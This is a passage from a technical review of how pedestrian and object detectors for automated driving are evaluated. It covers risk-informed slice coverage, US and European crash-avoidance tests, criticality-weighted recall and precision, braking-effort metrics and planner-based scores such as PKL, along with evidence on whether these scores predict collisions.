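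A stronger check would recreate individual real crossings in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions of each. If the detector found the person in both versions or missed them in both, for all 30 of 30 pairs, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below about 10 percent. The pairs should include crossings where the detector failed on the road, because a simulator that reproduces only successes is no use for finding failures.

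In the faster real run, all five detectors gave the sign a confidence near zero at the stopping distance. Mining for disagreement between detectors would have skipped this scene because they all agreed.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Adding a sixth setting with three levels would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 2,916, and using ten levels for each of the original five settings would increase it to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues suggest sampling combinations at random or searching near those that have already caused problems.

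### Stating which slices the test covered

Most evaluations have some data on common slices and almost none on rare ones, but an average score doesn't show which slices lack data. Hüger (2026), of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a procedure that does in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage.

Engineers begin by listing dangerous conditions. In the trial, Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for 15 to 25 slices relevant to pedestrian detection in German cities, then cut the list to six by hand. Each slice needs a simple rule that software can apply. For example, an image counts as night if it is dark enough, and as a possible occlusion if a detected person is close to a detected vehicle. Hüger dropped a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks because no simple rule could identify it.

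Each slice gets a weight. It is higher if a miss would be severe, if the condition is common, if people in it are hard to detect, and if good average results might lead people to trust the system too much. The score of an image is the sum of the weights of its slices:

$$r(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is 1 if image *x* belongs to slice *i* and 0 otherwise. An image with small pedestrians (0.15), a possible occlusion (0.23) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46. An optional term can raise the score of images on which detectors are uncertain. The team then examines as many of the highest-scoring images as its budget allows.

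Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings, with a budget of 200. The table shows how many images from each slice were in the sample.

| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | Highest-scoring 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrians | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
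| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

In the highest-scoring sample, 98.5 percent of the images belonged to a slice and contained at least one pedestrian the detector missed, compared with 34.0 percent in the random sample. Most of that gain comes from counting only images that belong to a slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 images did, so a random 200 would include about 73 of them, and 68 images in the random sample met both conditions. Nearly every image in a slice contained a miss, whatever its score. The detector, the smallest version of YOLOv8, missed 95.5 percent of the labeled pedestrians in the random sample, so a better detector would be a harder test of the method.

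The selection also depends on the detector it is meant to test. Three of the six slices require the detector to have found someone, so an image in which it missed everybody scores zero on all three. The detector missed a smaller share of people in the high-scoring sample (87.3 percent), partly because the method chose images where the detector had found somebody. Hüger warns that such tags can share the detector's blind spots. Laser scans or human labels would avoid the problem.

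The most useful part of the protocol is its reporting rule, under which the team publishes every result but states which dangerous slices, here night and glare, have too little data to support a conclusion. With only two night images, a detector that found everyone could still have a miss rate of up to 78 percent. Hüger sets no minimum number for a slice, but the rule of three can supply one. A report might state that the night slice has two encounters and needs 300 to support a claim that the miss rate is under 1 percent.

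The scoring can cause gaps. A simple set of hand-written rules that Hüger used for comparison picked all three available glare images, but the scoring picked none because more than 200 images scored higher. Hüger had also given glare and blur lower weights because they were uncommon in the 1,000 images. Reserving places in the sample for each slice, which Hüger suggests for future work, would fix this. Estimates of how often a condition occurs should also come from road statistics, not from the test set.

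No list of slices is complete. The six slices include none for children or wheelchair users, because brightness and box size cannot identify them. Automatic slice discovery can only find groups already in the data.

### The official pedestrian tests

Regulators and rating organizations run their own rare-case tests on finished cars. The US rule on automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, sets out six pedestrian scenarios, according to the text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

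| What the mannequin does | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the right and meets the right side of the car's front | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult walks out from the right and meets the middle | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult runs out from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child walks out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult stands in the road, facing away | 10–55 | Day and dark |
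| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 | Day and dark |

To pass, the car must warn the driver and avoid touching the mannequin without the driver's help. The text does not allow for occasional failures. In the dark tests, the light on the road is at most 0.2 lux, a hundredth of the 20 lux that US guidance recommends at crosswalks. Testers use low beams and high beams separately in these tests.

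The child scenario closely resembles the child between the vans. The mannequin walks at 5 km/h, and the sides of the parked cars are at least 2.2 meters from the center of the test car's path. The child therefore comes into view about 1.6 seconds before reaching the impact point, and at 50 km/h the test car covers 22 meters in that time. The earlier braking formula, without its safety margin and with the test track's friction of 1.02, gives about 15 meters for the car to process the image and stop. That leaves the detector roughly half a second to find the child, or less than 0.2 seconds on dry asphalt with a friction of 0.7.

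Testers use a dry track and don't run in rain or fog. The tests include no child at night, no wheelchair and no reflective clothing. The rule makes up for its small number of scenarios by letting the tester pick any speed in the range. A single successful run proves very little statistically, but US carmakers certify their own cars without knowing which speed the government will choose, so they have to make the system work at all of them.

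The rule's legal status is unsettled. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' trade group asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reconsidered the rule. The November 2026 proposal to delay it is open for public comment for 60 days after publication, so the September 2029 deadline stands for now. NHTSA justifies the delay by citing early tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It had earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted by Perez, finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to deploy driverless cars faster, since they also rely on automatic braking.

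Ratings have no legal force, but carmakers advertise them. IIHS runs each scenario three times at each speed and awards points based on the average speed reduction, according to its *Front crash prevention*. The two crossing scenarios count most because they represent the most common pedestrian crashes. Night runs use both low and high beams. For 2026, the basic award requires an acceptable or good pedestrian rating, and the top award requires a good one.

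Cars that behave very differently can have the same average speed reduction. Suppose two cars each approach the mannequin three times at 40 km/h. One avoids it twice and doesn't brake at all the third time, while the other slows to 13 km/h before hitting it in every run. Both cut their speed by an average of about 67 percent. Both would also fail the US rule, which is stricter than an average but less useful for telling mediocre systems apart. Three runs are also too few to estimate reliability, since a car that avoids the mannequin in all three could still fail up to 63 percent of the time.

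*Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* reports that Euro NCAP, the European rating program, gives frontal collisions 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance in its 2026 scheme. Its adult and child mannequins follow an international standard, ISO 19206-2. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), testing starts with predictions of how the car will perform, which laboratories then check with tests. This covers far more situations than a laboratory could test, but relies on the checks to catch wrong predictions. If a tenth of the predictions were wrong, 10 randomly chosen checks would have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one, and 30 would have a 96 percent chance.

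### Varying the mannequin

A test mannequin has to look like a person to cameras and radar, and it has to look the same in every laboratory so that results are comparable. Because carmakers know its specifications, a company that wants a good rating can collect thousands of images of the mannequin in its usual clothes and tune the system until it brakes reliably for the mannequin, without making the system much better at detecting people. This can happen without cheating, because engineers naturally work on the cases that the test measures.

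The evidence fits this worry but doesn't prove it. When IIHS added its night test in 2022, 19 of the first 23 vehicles had one of the two best ratings by day, but only four earned the top rating in the dark. By 2025, cars did far better at night in AAA's tests. This suggests that carmakers respond to what organizations test, so tests are useful, but their designers need to be careful about what they leave out. The failures with reflective strips at IIHS reveal one such omission, but we can't tell from them whether manufacturers had tuned their systems to the standard mannequin. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may have been inadequate instead.

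Euro NCAP has responded by varying the conditions. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward systems that work consistently in realistic conditions, not only in idealized ones. Euro NCAP calls these variations robustness layers, and its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists changes in speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare. In one variation, the adult mannequin crosses at 8 km/h. Clothing is not among the document's five headings for frontal collisions.

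Testing more variations takes more runs. Kidd and Spivey tested 26 combinations of clothing, lighting, headlights and walking direction, with up to three runs of each. With three cars, that could have taken 234 runs. They needed only 167 because they stopped testing a combination once a car had barely braked twice in a row or almost stopped twice in a row.

Testing organizations could also draw a few combinations at random each year from a published list of clothing, body sizes, mobility aids and lighting, and test every car on the same ones. Carmakers would have to prepare for the whole list, and buyers could still compare results. Regulators have less freedom, because US law requires safety standards to be objective. But FMVSS 127 already lets testers choose any speed within a range, and a future version could do the same for clothing.

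## Weighting each missed object by its danger

Within a slice, an ordinary test counts every missed person the same, whether they are on the far sidewalk or one step from the car. A safety-weighted metric weights each object by its criticality, which is how much detecting it at that moment matters for safety. A cost matrix treats misses and false alarms differently, and criticality weights also account for where the object is and how it moves.

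Suppose five pedestrians have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.0.

| What the detector misses | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first person | 4 of 5, or 80% | 1.1 of 2.0, or 55% |
| Two of the distant people, weighted 0.1 each | 3 of 5, or 60% | 1.8 of 2.0, or 90% |

The detector that misses the person in most danger scores higher than the other on plain recall but lower on weighted recall. The weighted ranking is only as good as the weights, and researchers have proposed several ways to set them.

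### Distance, path and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, build an object criticality model from three quantities. These are the object's distance from the car now (*d*), the distance at which it would pass the car if both kept their speed and direction (*r*), and the time until that closest point (*t*). Each becomes a score between 0 and 1:

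$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D^2}\right),\quad \kappa_r = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right),\quad \kappa_t = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{t^2}{T^2}\right)$$

The evaluator chooses the limits *D*, *R* and *T*, beyond which a score is zero. An object that is moving away gets zero for the last two scores. The weight combines all three:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

The formula comes from reliability engineering, where it gives the chance that at least one of three independent parts works. The scores here are not probabilities, but the formula still gives a high weight if any one score is high.

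This property can also make the weights nearly useless for telling who is in more danger. The table applies the formulas to five people near a car traveling at 55 km/h. The wide limits, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in one of their examples, are 30 meters, 20 meters and 8 seconds. The tight limits are 25 meters, 5 meters and 2 seconds.

| Person | Weight, wide limits | Weight, tight limits |
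|---|---|---|
| Child stepping into the car's path, 20 m ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adult standing on the sidewalk, 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Adult standing on the sidewalk, 60 m ahead and 3 m to the side | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Adult standing in a park, 20 m ahead and 18 m to the side | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Adult standing 10 m behind the car | 0.89 | 0.84 |

With the wide limits, the adult in the park gets almost the same weight as the child, because the car will draw level with both in 1.3 seconds and the time score ignores how far to the side they are. The adult behind the car gets a high weight from distance alone. Multiplying the passing-distance score by the time score would give the child 0.97, the adult in the park 0.18 and the adult behind the car 0. Evaluators should try any weighting formula on a few sketched scenes like these before using it on a dataset.

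The weights then go into modified versions of recall and precision:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}} \kappa}, \qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa' + \sum_{\text{false alarms}} \kappa'}$$

Here κ is the weight calculated from the labels, and κ′ is the weight calculated from the position and speed that the detector reports. Neither score can exceed 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi call the recall score safety-weighted. They call the precision score reliability-weighted because a false alarm close to the self-driving car can interrupt the drive. A detector that places a nearby car too far away loses recall even though it found that car.

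Using κ′ in the recall formula creates a loophole. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian weighted 0.9 and reports the three distant people as closer than they are, so each gets a weight of 0.4. The numerator is 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0, and weighted recall is 100 percent despite the miss. Weighted precision drops to 55 percent, so someone who reads both numbers can still see the error. Using the labeled weights throughout the recall formula would close the loophole.

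### How much the rankings change

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on the 150 validation sequences of nuScenes. They scored only cars, although the formulas work for any object. For each of 1,500 combinations of the three limits, they compared the detectors' ranking by weighted average precision with their ranking by ordinary average precision. When a detection had to be within 0.5 meters of the real car, the two rankings differed for 567 combinations. When it could be up to 4 meters away, they differed for 1,425.

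Most of these changes swap detectors that were already close. At the 4-meter limit, REG1.6 had the highest ordinary average precision, 88.9 to SSNREG's 88.6. With one set of weights, SSNREG led 92.9 to 92.6. The two camera-only detectors were far behind on both scores. Weighting might change a team's choice between two similar detectors, but a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence either way.

A company could also pick whichever of the 1,500 combinations favors its product. An evaluator should set the limits before seeing any results, preferably based on the car's stopping distance, and check whether small changes to them alter the ranking.

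Weighting can make a detector look better as well as worse. To find nearly all the cars, SSNREG had to accept so many false alarms that its unweighted precision collapsed. But with some limits it reached a weighted recall of 90 percent with a weighted precision above 80 percent, because the cars it struggled with were mostly far away. For a detector that will work at low speed, the weighted result may be fairer.

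A car could also use criticality while driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, tested this with two detectors on 10 nuScenes sequences. They measured how much a planner's preferred paths differed from those it would prefer with perfect detections. Discarding low-criticality detections cut the median difference from 22.7 to 9.0 for one detector and hardly changed the results for the other. They chose the criticality thresholds on the same 10 sequences, which makes the gain look larger than it would be on new ones.

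They then kept every detection with high criticality, however low its confidence. A cost matrix would lead to a similar rule, because it gives a higher penalty to missing a nearby object. The median difference rose to 27.3, because many of the extra detections were phantoms. In one scene, though, the rule kept a bus that the detector had found with too little confidence, and the planned path moved closer to the right one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest a gentler rule that lowers the confidence threshold gradually as criticality rises, but they have not tested it. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that criticality scores make driving safer.

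### A zero for one missed cyclist

A weighted average can still be high when a detector misses someone who is about to die. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first presented in 2020, prevent this by multiplying instead of averaging:

$$S = f_{\text{collision}} \times f_{\text{time}} \times \frac{\text{detection accuracy} + \text{detection precision}}{2}$$

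Detection accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false alarms) to real objects. Detection precision is the average overlap between matched boxes. The time factor falls from 1 to 0 as the detector takes longer to report an object that has come dangerously close.

To calculate the collision factor, software predicts where the car and every labeled object will be for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. An object is relevant if it is predicted to come closer than the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for how much room a car should leave. If the detector missed a relevant object, the software estimates the impact speed and sets the factor to 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a likely death. The worst miss in the frame determines the factor.

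Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a street scene from KITTI that contains nine objects. The detector finds five and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 5/9, or 56 percent. Two of the four missed objects are relevant, and one of those is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill, so the safety score is 0. If the worst outcome had been minor injuries, the score could have been as high as 0.58. The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording to make a collision likely, so the scene shows how the score works but not how often detectors miss cyclists in danger.

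They also scored three detectors on KITTI and on three simulated scenes. Each cell gives the mean average precision and then the safety score.

| Scene | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.64, 0.46 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.19 |
| Simulated crossing | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.16 |
| Simulated country road | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.30, 0.52 | 0.14, 0.79 |

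On KITTI, Faster R-CNN is well ahead of YOLOv3 on average precision and slightly behind on safety. On the country road, RRC finds only 14 percent of the objects but scores 0.79, which counts as "very good" on the researchers' scale. The scene has two objects, and one is too far away to matter, so the rating is defensible for this road at this moment. But a reader who sees only "very good" would not know that the detector misses most of what is there.

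Several of the same researchers later revised the method. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that the time and collision factors measure much the same thing, and that RSS distances work poorly in dangerous situations. Their weight for a missed object is its criticality multiplied by the severity of a collision. For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC), the time until the two would hit each other:

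$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(\text{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

This gives 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. A pedestrian counts as fully critical within about 5 or 6 meters of the car, the distance someone can walk in four seconds. The object score then counts the worst miss 16 times and the next worst 4 times:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+\sum_{i\ge 2} w_i}{16c_0+4c_1+\sum_{i\ge 2} c_i}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of an object the detector missed and $c$ is the object's criticality. In one simulated scene, the car approaches an intersection and the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds nearly everything else. The researchers produced the misses with a statistical model of a sensor, so they have not yet shown how real detectors compare on this score.

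The severity part brings back the dispute about pricing lives. It uses a statistical model of pedestrian crashes in which the risk of serious injury or death rises with the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h the modeled risk is 63 percent for a 10-year-old and 91 percent for a 70-year-old. These become severity scores of 0.51 and 0.72, so missing the child counts about 30 percent less than missing the 70-year-old. The injury statistics may be right, but few people would accept that weighting if a company stated it openly. An evaluator can avoid it by using the same age for every pedestrian.

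### How hard the car would have to brake

A weight of 0.8 has no unit, and it is hard to say what a total of 0.8 means for a driver. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how much braking or steering an error would demand. If the car is closing on an object at speed *v* from a distance *R*, and takes time *τ* to react, the steady braking it needs is

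$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R-v\tau)}$$

For a missed object, they record the highest value of *a* during the miss and call it the maximum deceleration rate. Their version also allows for the object speeding up or slowing down. They treat values below 2 m/s² as safe, 4 to 6 as critical and above 6 as imminent danger.

Suppose a car is traveling at 55 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and a child is standing in the road. If the detector first finds the child at 60 meters, the car has to brake at 2.1 m/s². At 30 meters it has to brake at 4.6 m/s², which is critical on their scale, and at 20 meters it has to brake at 7.6 m/s², which is imminent danger. The measure therefore depends on when the detector finds the child, which an average over single frames does not show.

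For a false alarm that persists, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking it requires by how long it lasts. They call the result the false speed reduction. In one nuScenes recording, a detector reported a nonexistent vehicle about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds. The braking required was gentle throughout, at most 1.6 m/s², but the false speed reduction was 7.2 m/s, nearly all of the car's speed of about 8 m/s. On the same measure, a false alarm that lasts half a second in front of the car may hardly count.

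The calculation uses the car's recorded speed in every frame, as if the car had never slowed down for the phantom, so the total isn't a literal loss of speed. The worst phantom in the study has a false speed reduction of 200 meters per second, or 720 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues compared three systems for detecting and following vehicles on the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172, but they lasted longer and together required about 50 percent more braking. On Argoverse 2 the order was reversed. BEVFusion, which combines laser scans with camera images, had by far the least braking demand from phantom cars on nuScenes but the most from missed cars. All three systems ran at the same confidence threshold, which can suit one detector better than another.

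A third measure, lateral evasion acceleration, is the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer clear of the missed object. In one scene, a detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames. Stopping behind it would have taken 10 m/s² of braking, the maximum on the scale, but steering around it would have taken only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The calculation doesn't use a map, so it cannot show whether there was a free lane to move into.

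Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the critical thresholds. The number of errors above them depends heavily on how the software decides whether a collision is possible. A loose check counts a collision as possible if the car and the object could meet within five seconds if either accelerated, braked or turned within normal limits. A strict check counts one as possible if their bounding boxes would overlap when both continue their current motion. The table shows the cars and trucks missed on nuScenes, combined across the three systems.

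| Collision check | Misses that passed the check | Critical or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12,446 | 2,946 |
| Strict | 303 | 47 |

With the loose check, the software rates too many missed objects as critical. About 90 percent of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the self-driving car's path, and half of them were more than 20 meters to the side. With the strict check, it rates too few as critical, because the check doesn't account for people who might turn. For example, an adult waiting at the curb is standing still, so their predicted path never crosses the car's. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors that deserve a closer look, and advise against using them to certify that a system is safe. They tested only cars and trucks.

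### People who may change direction

Cars cannot move sideways, but a pedestrian can stop, turn or run. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a rule for vulnerable road users that accounts for this freedom of movement. The software draws a zone around each pedestrian that contains every place they could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 meters per second. The zone is roughly a circle, shifted slightly forward because turning around takes time. The software draws another zone for the car, and the pedestrian is critical if the two could be in the same place at the same time. Any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance is also critical.

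The rule was tested on simulated crash scenes from the DeepAccident dataset. Precision is the share of pedestrians marked critical by the rule who are also labeled critical in the dataset, and recall is the share of pedestrians labeled critical in the dataset that the rule finds.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Time from the first evasive move to the crash | 0.09 | 0.97 |
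| RSS distances | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| New rule for vulnerable road users | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Time to collision, the most familiar measure, failed to flag 97 percent of the critical pedestrians. The new rule is clearly better than the older ones but still fails to flag more than half. If an evaluator counted only the pedestrians it flags, a detector could miss the others without losing any points.

Nobody knows how many of those pedestrians were in danger, because there is no agreed definition of criticality. The researchers made the labels themselves, partly by combining older rules, including RSS and time to collision, and partly by checking whether the zone a pedestrian could reach crossed the car's actual path. The new rule uses a similar zone, so the test partly compares the method with itself. The paper's best result has the same problem. A model that learned to predict the labels for all kinds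 of road user had an F1 score of 0.94, which mostly shows that a model can learn the labeling rules. The researchers also chose its decision threshold on the test data.

In cities, zones like these treat almost everyone on a narrow sidewalk just ahead of the car as critical, because someone 2 meters from the car's path can reach it in 0.7 seconds at a fast walk. Treating a child as critical is reasonable, because a child's next move is hard to predict. But if everyone nearby has the same weight, the weighted recall is just the recall among people near the car, and counting everyone within the stopping distance would give much the same result with fewer assumptions.

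### Problems with the weights

Most driving data come from cars driven by people, whose reactions can make a dangerous miss look harmless. Suppose the driver saw the child and slowed from 55 to 20 km/h, and the detector lost the child when the car was 15 meters away. By the braking formula, the car needs to decelerate at only 1.2 m/s², which counts as safe. At 55 km/h it would need 11 m/s², more than the scale's maximum. An evaluator can correct for this by recalculating the weights with the speed limit or the speed just before the driver reacted.

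People hidden from the sensors are harder to weight, because they may have no label. Ceccarelli and Montecchi assume that every object is in the car's line of sight. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, assume that the labels contain no errors. An unlabeled child behind a van adds nothing to either score, despite being among the most critical people on the street.

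Simulated scenes avoid this because the simulator records everyone's position, as Volk and colleagues point out. In recorded video, annotators can trace a child's position backward from the frame where the child comes into view. The most useful measure may then be the delay between the first frame showing any part of the child and the first detection.

Weighted recall can also hide dangerous misses when the many objects at low risk together outweigh the few in danger. Suppose a test has 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 are in danger and have a weight of 0.9 each. If the other 980 have a weight of 0.1 each, the weights add up to 116. A detector that misses all 20 people in danger has a weighted recall of 84 percent, the same as one that finds all 20 but misses 180 of the others.

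Reducing the small weights to 0.01 fixes that, since the first detector's weighted recall drops to 35 percent. But the score then depends almost entirely on 20 people, and missing one more of them lowers it by 3.2 points. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 1,000 pedestrians have an effective sample size of about 517. With weights of 0.9 and 0.01, it falls to about 47, so a comparison between two good detectors could easily depend on one or two people.

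Volk and colleagues multiply the score by zero after a fatal miss. This keeps the miss from disappearing into an average, but one such miss then gives the same score as ten. It is simpler to report the number of people found and missed in each band of weight, such as above 0.8, 0.3 to 0.8 and below 0.3. Someone should also look at every miss in the top band. The rule of three applies to that band on its own, so distant pedestrians in the test do not add to its sample size.

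A score for rare dangerous events can also stop distinguishing between systems once most of them do well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that planners' collision scores correlated at only 0.45 with their simulated driving quality, because nearly all the planners scored close to the maximum.

### Whether weighted scores predict collisions

The strongest reason to use a weighted score would be that it predicts crashes better than a plain one. Two groups have tested this by running detectors in simulated cars and counting collisions. A correlation of 1 would mean that collisions fall in exact proportion as the score rises.

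Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They drove a simulated car with each detector along 36 routes in heavy traffic, using the same planner each time. Their weighted score divides each object's importance by its distance from the car, so it needs no predicted path.

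*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the 2022 paper on labels, reports the other comparison. Its score grades the position of each box by multiplying the share of the object that the box covers, as seen from the car, by a distance ratio. The ratio is 1 if the box is no farther away than the object and less than 1 if the box is farther away. If a box covers 90 percent of a truck that is 20 meters away, it scores 0.90 when it is 2 meters too near and about 0.82 when it is 2 meters too far. If the planner places the truck farther away than it is, the car may brake too late.

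| Study | Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | 0.903 |
| Schreier and colleagues | nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision, weighted by distance | 0.955 |
| Liao and colleagues | Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| Liao and colleagues | nuScenes Detection Score | 0.806 |
| Liao and colleagues | nuScenes Detection Score combined with their own | 0.925 |

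The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. In both studies, the score that accounts for danger predicts collisions best, by a small margin in the first study and a large one in the second. With 16 detectors, the 95 percent ranges for 0.903 and 0.955 are about 0.74 to 0.97 and 0.87 to 0.98, so chance could explain some of the difference. Plain average precision also did well there, probably helped by the half-trained detectors, which made it easier to tell good detectors from bad ones.

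Weighting by distance made the scores of Schreier and colleagues better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting overall driving quality, which also counts how much of the route the car completes. They suggest that the weighted score favors cautious cars that complete less of the route. Liao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a detector placing every box directly in front of the car would be perfectly safe by their rule, but the car would never move. Both groups therefore treat the ordinary scores as worth keeping.

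These results support simple weights for distance and box position. The criticality model, the score of Volk and colleagues, the effort measures and the rule for vulnerable road users use more elaborate weights, but the papers that introduced them report no such test, so it is unknown whether they would do better than dividing by distance. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and the correlations could be different with a planner that reacts differently to errors.

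Liao and colleagues changed the detection training of SparseDrive, a driving model that learns detection and planning together, so that it paid more attention to the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, a reduction of nearly 30 percent, while the nuScenes Detection Score fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A team choosing between the two versions by detection score would have kept the one with more collisions. The test used nuScenes recordings, in which the other road users cannot react to what the car does.

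## Testing perception inside the whole vehicle

A detector's miss leads to a crash only if it lasts until the car can no longer stop and nothing else in the car makes up for it. After the detector, a tracker links each object's detections from frame to frame, a predictor estimates where the object will go, and the planner chooses a path. Each step can correct a detector's error or make it more dangerous. Counting collisions in simulated drives tests the whole chain but takes many runs. A test that takes less computing compares the planner's path with and without the detector's errors.

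### Running the planner twice

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose a score called planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their software runs a planner once on the objects that annotators labeled and once on the objects that the detector reported. Each time, the planner returns a probability for every place the car could be at each moment over the next four seconds. PKL adds up how far the two sets of probabilities diverge:

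$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(P_\Delta \,\|\, Q_\Delta\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a possible position of the car, Δ is the time ahead, and $P$ comes from the true objects, while $Q$ comes from the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose that, at one moment, the planner has to put the car either short of or past the child between the vans. Given the true objects, it assigns "short" a probability of 90 percent. If the detector misses the child, that falls to 5 percent, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or 2.38. If the detector instead misses an adult on the far sidewalk, "short" might fall only to 88 percent, and the divergence is 0.002, so the two misses get very different scores without anyone having to choose a weight for either person.

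The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded car paths in nuScenes. When Philion and colleagues removed vehicles from the labels, PKL rose more for close and fast vehicles, while the nuScenes Detection Score stayed about the same. In the worst scene for one leading detector, it reported a nonexistent object right in front of the car, which made the planner stop instead of driving on.

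As a check on the rankings, online workers compared pairs of two-second clips of the same scene with different artificial errors and judged which errors were more dangerous. The 75 scenes were selected because PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed on them. Workers agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses. Treating each scene as a single observation gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the preference is clear. But some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and a judgment about a clip is weaker evidence of danger than a collision.

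### Which planner to use

PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much harm the change would do. If the example is reversed, so that the street is empty and a phantom detection raises the probability of stopping from 5 to 90 percent, the divergence is 1.99, close to the 2.38 for missing the child. An evaluator who thinks a miss is far worse than a needless stop still needs a cost matrix.

The score also depends on the planner. In the original version, the planner's input shows which patches of ground the boxes cover but not their labels. The planner therefore can't distinguish a person from a trash can of the same size, although a real planner might treat them very differently.

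*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that, overall, PKL ranked three detectors in the same order as mean average precision, but that the two scores behaved differently at intersections, at higher speeds, in the rain and at night. While the car stood still, the two best detectors were almost tied on PKL, at 0.13 and 0.14, although their mean average precision was 0.49 and 0.62. The planner was not given a route, so at intersections it had no information about whether the car was supposed to turn left or right.

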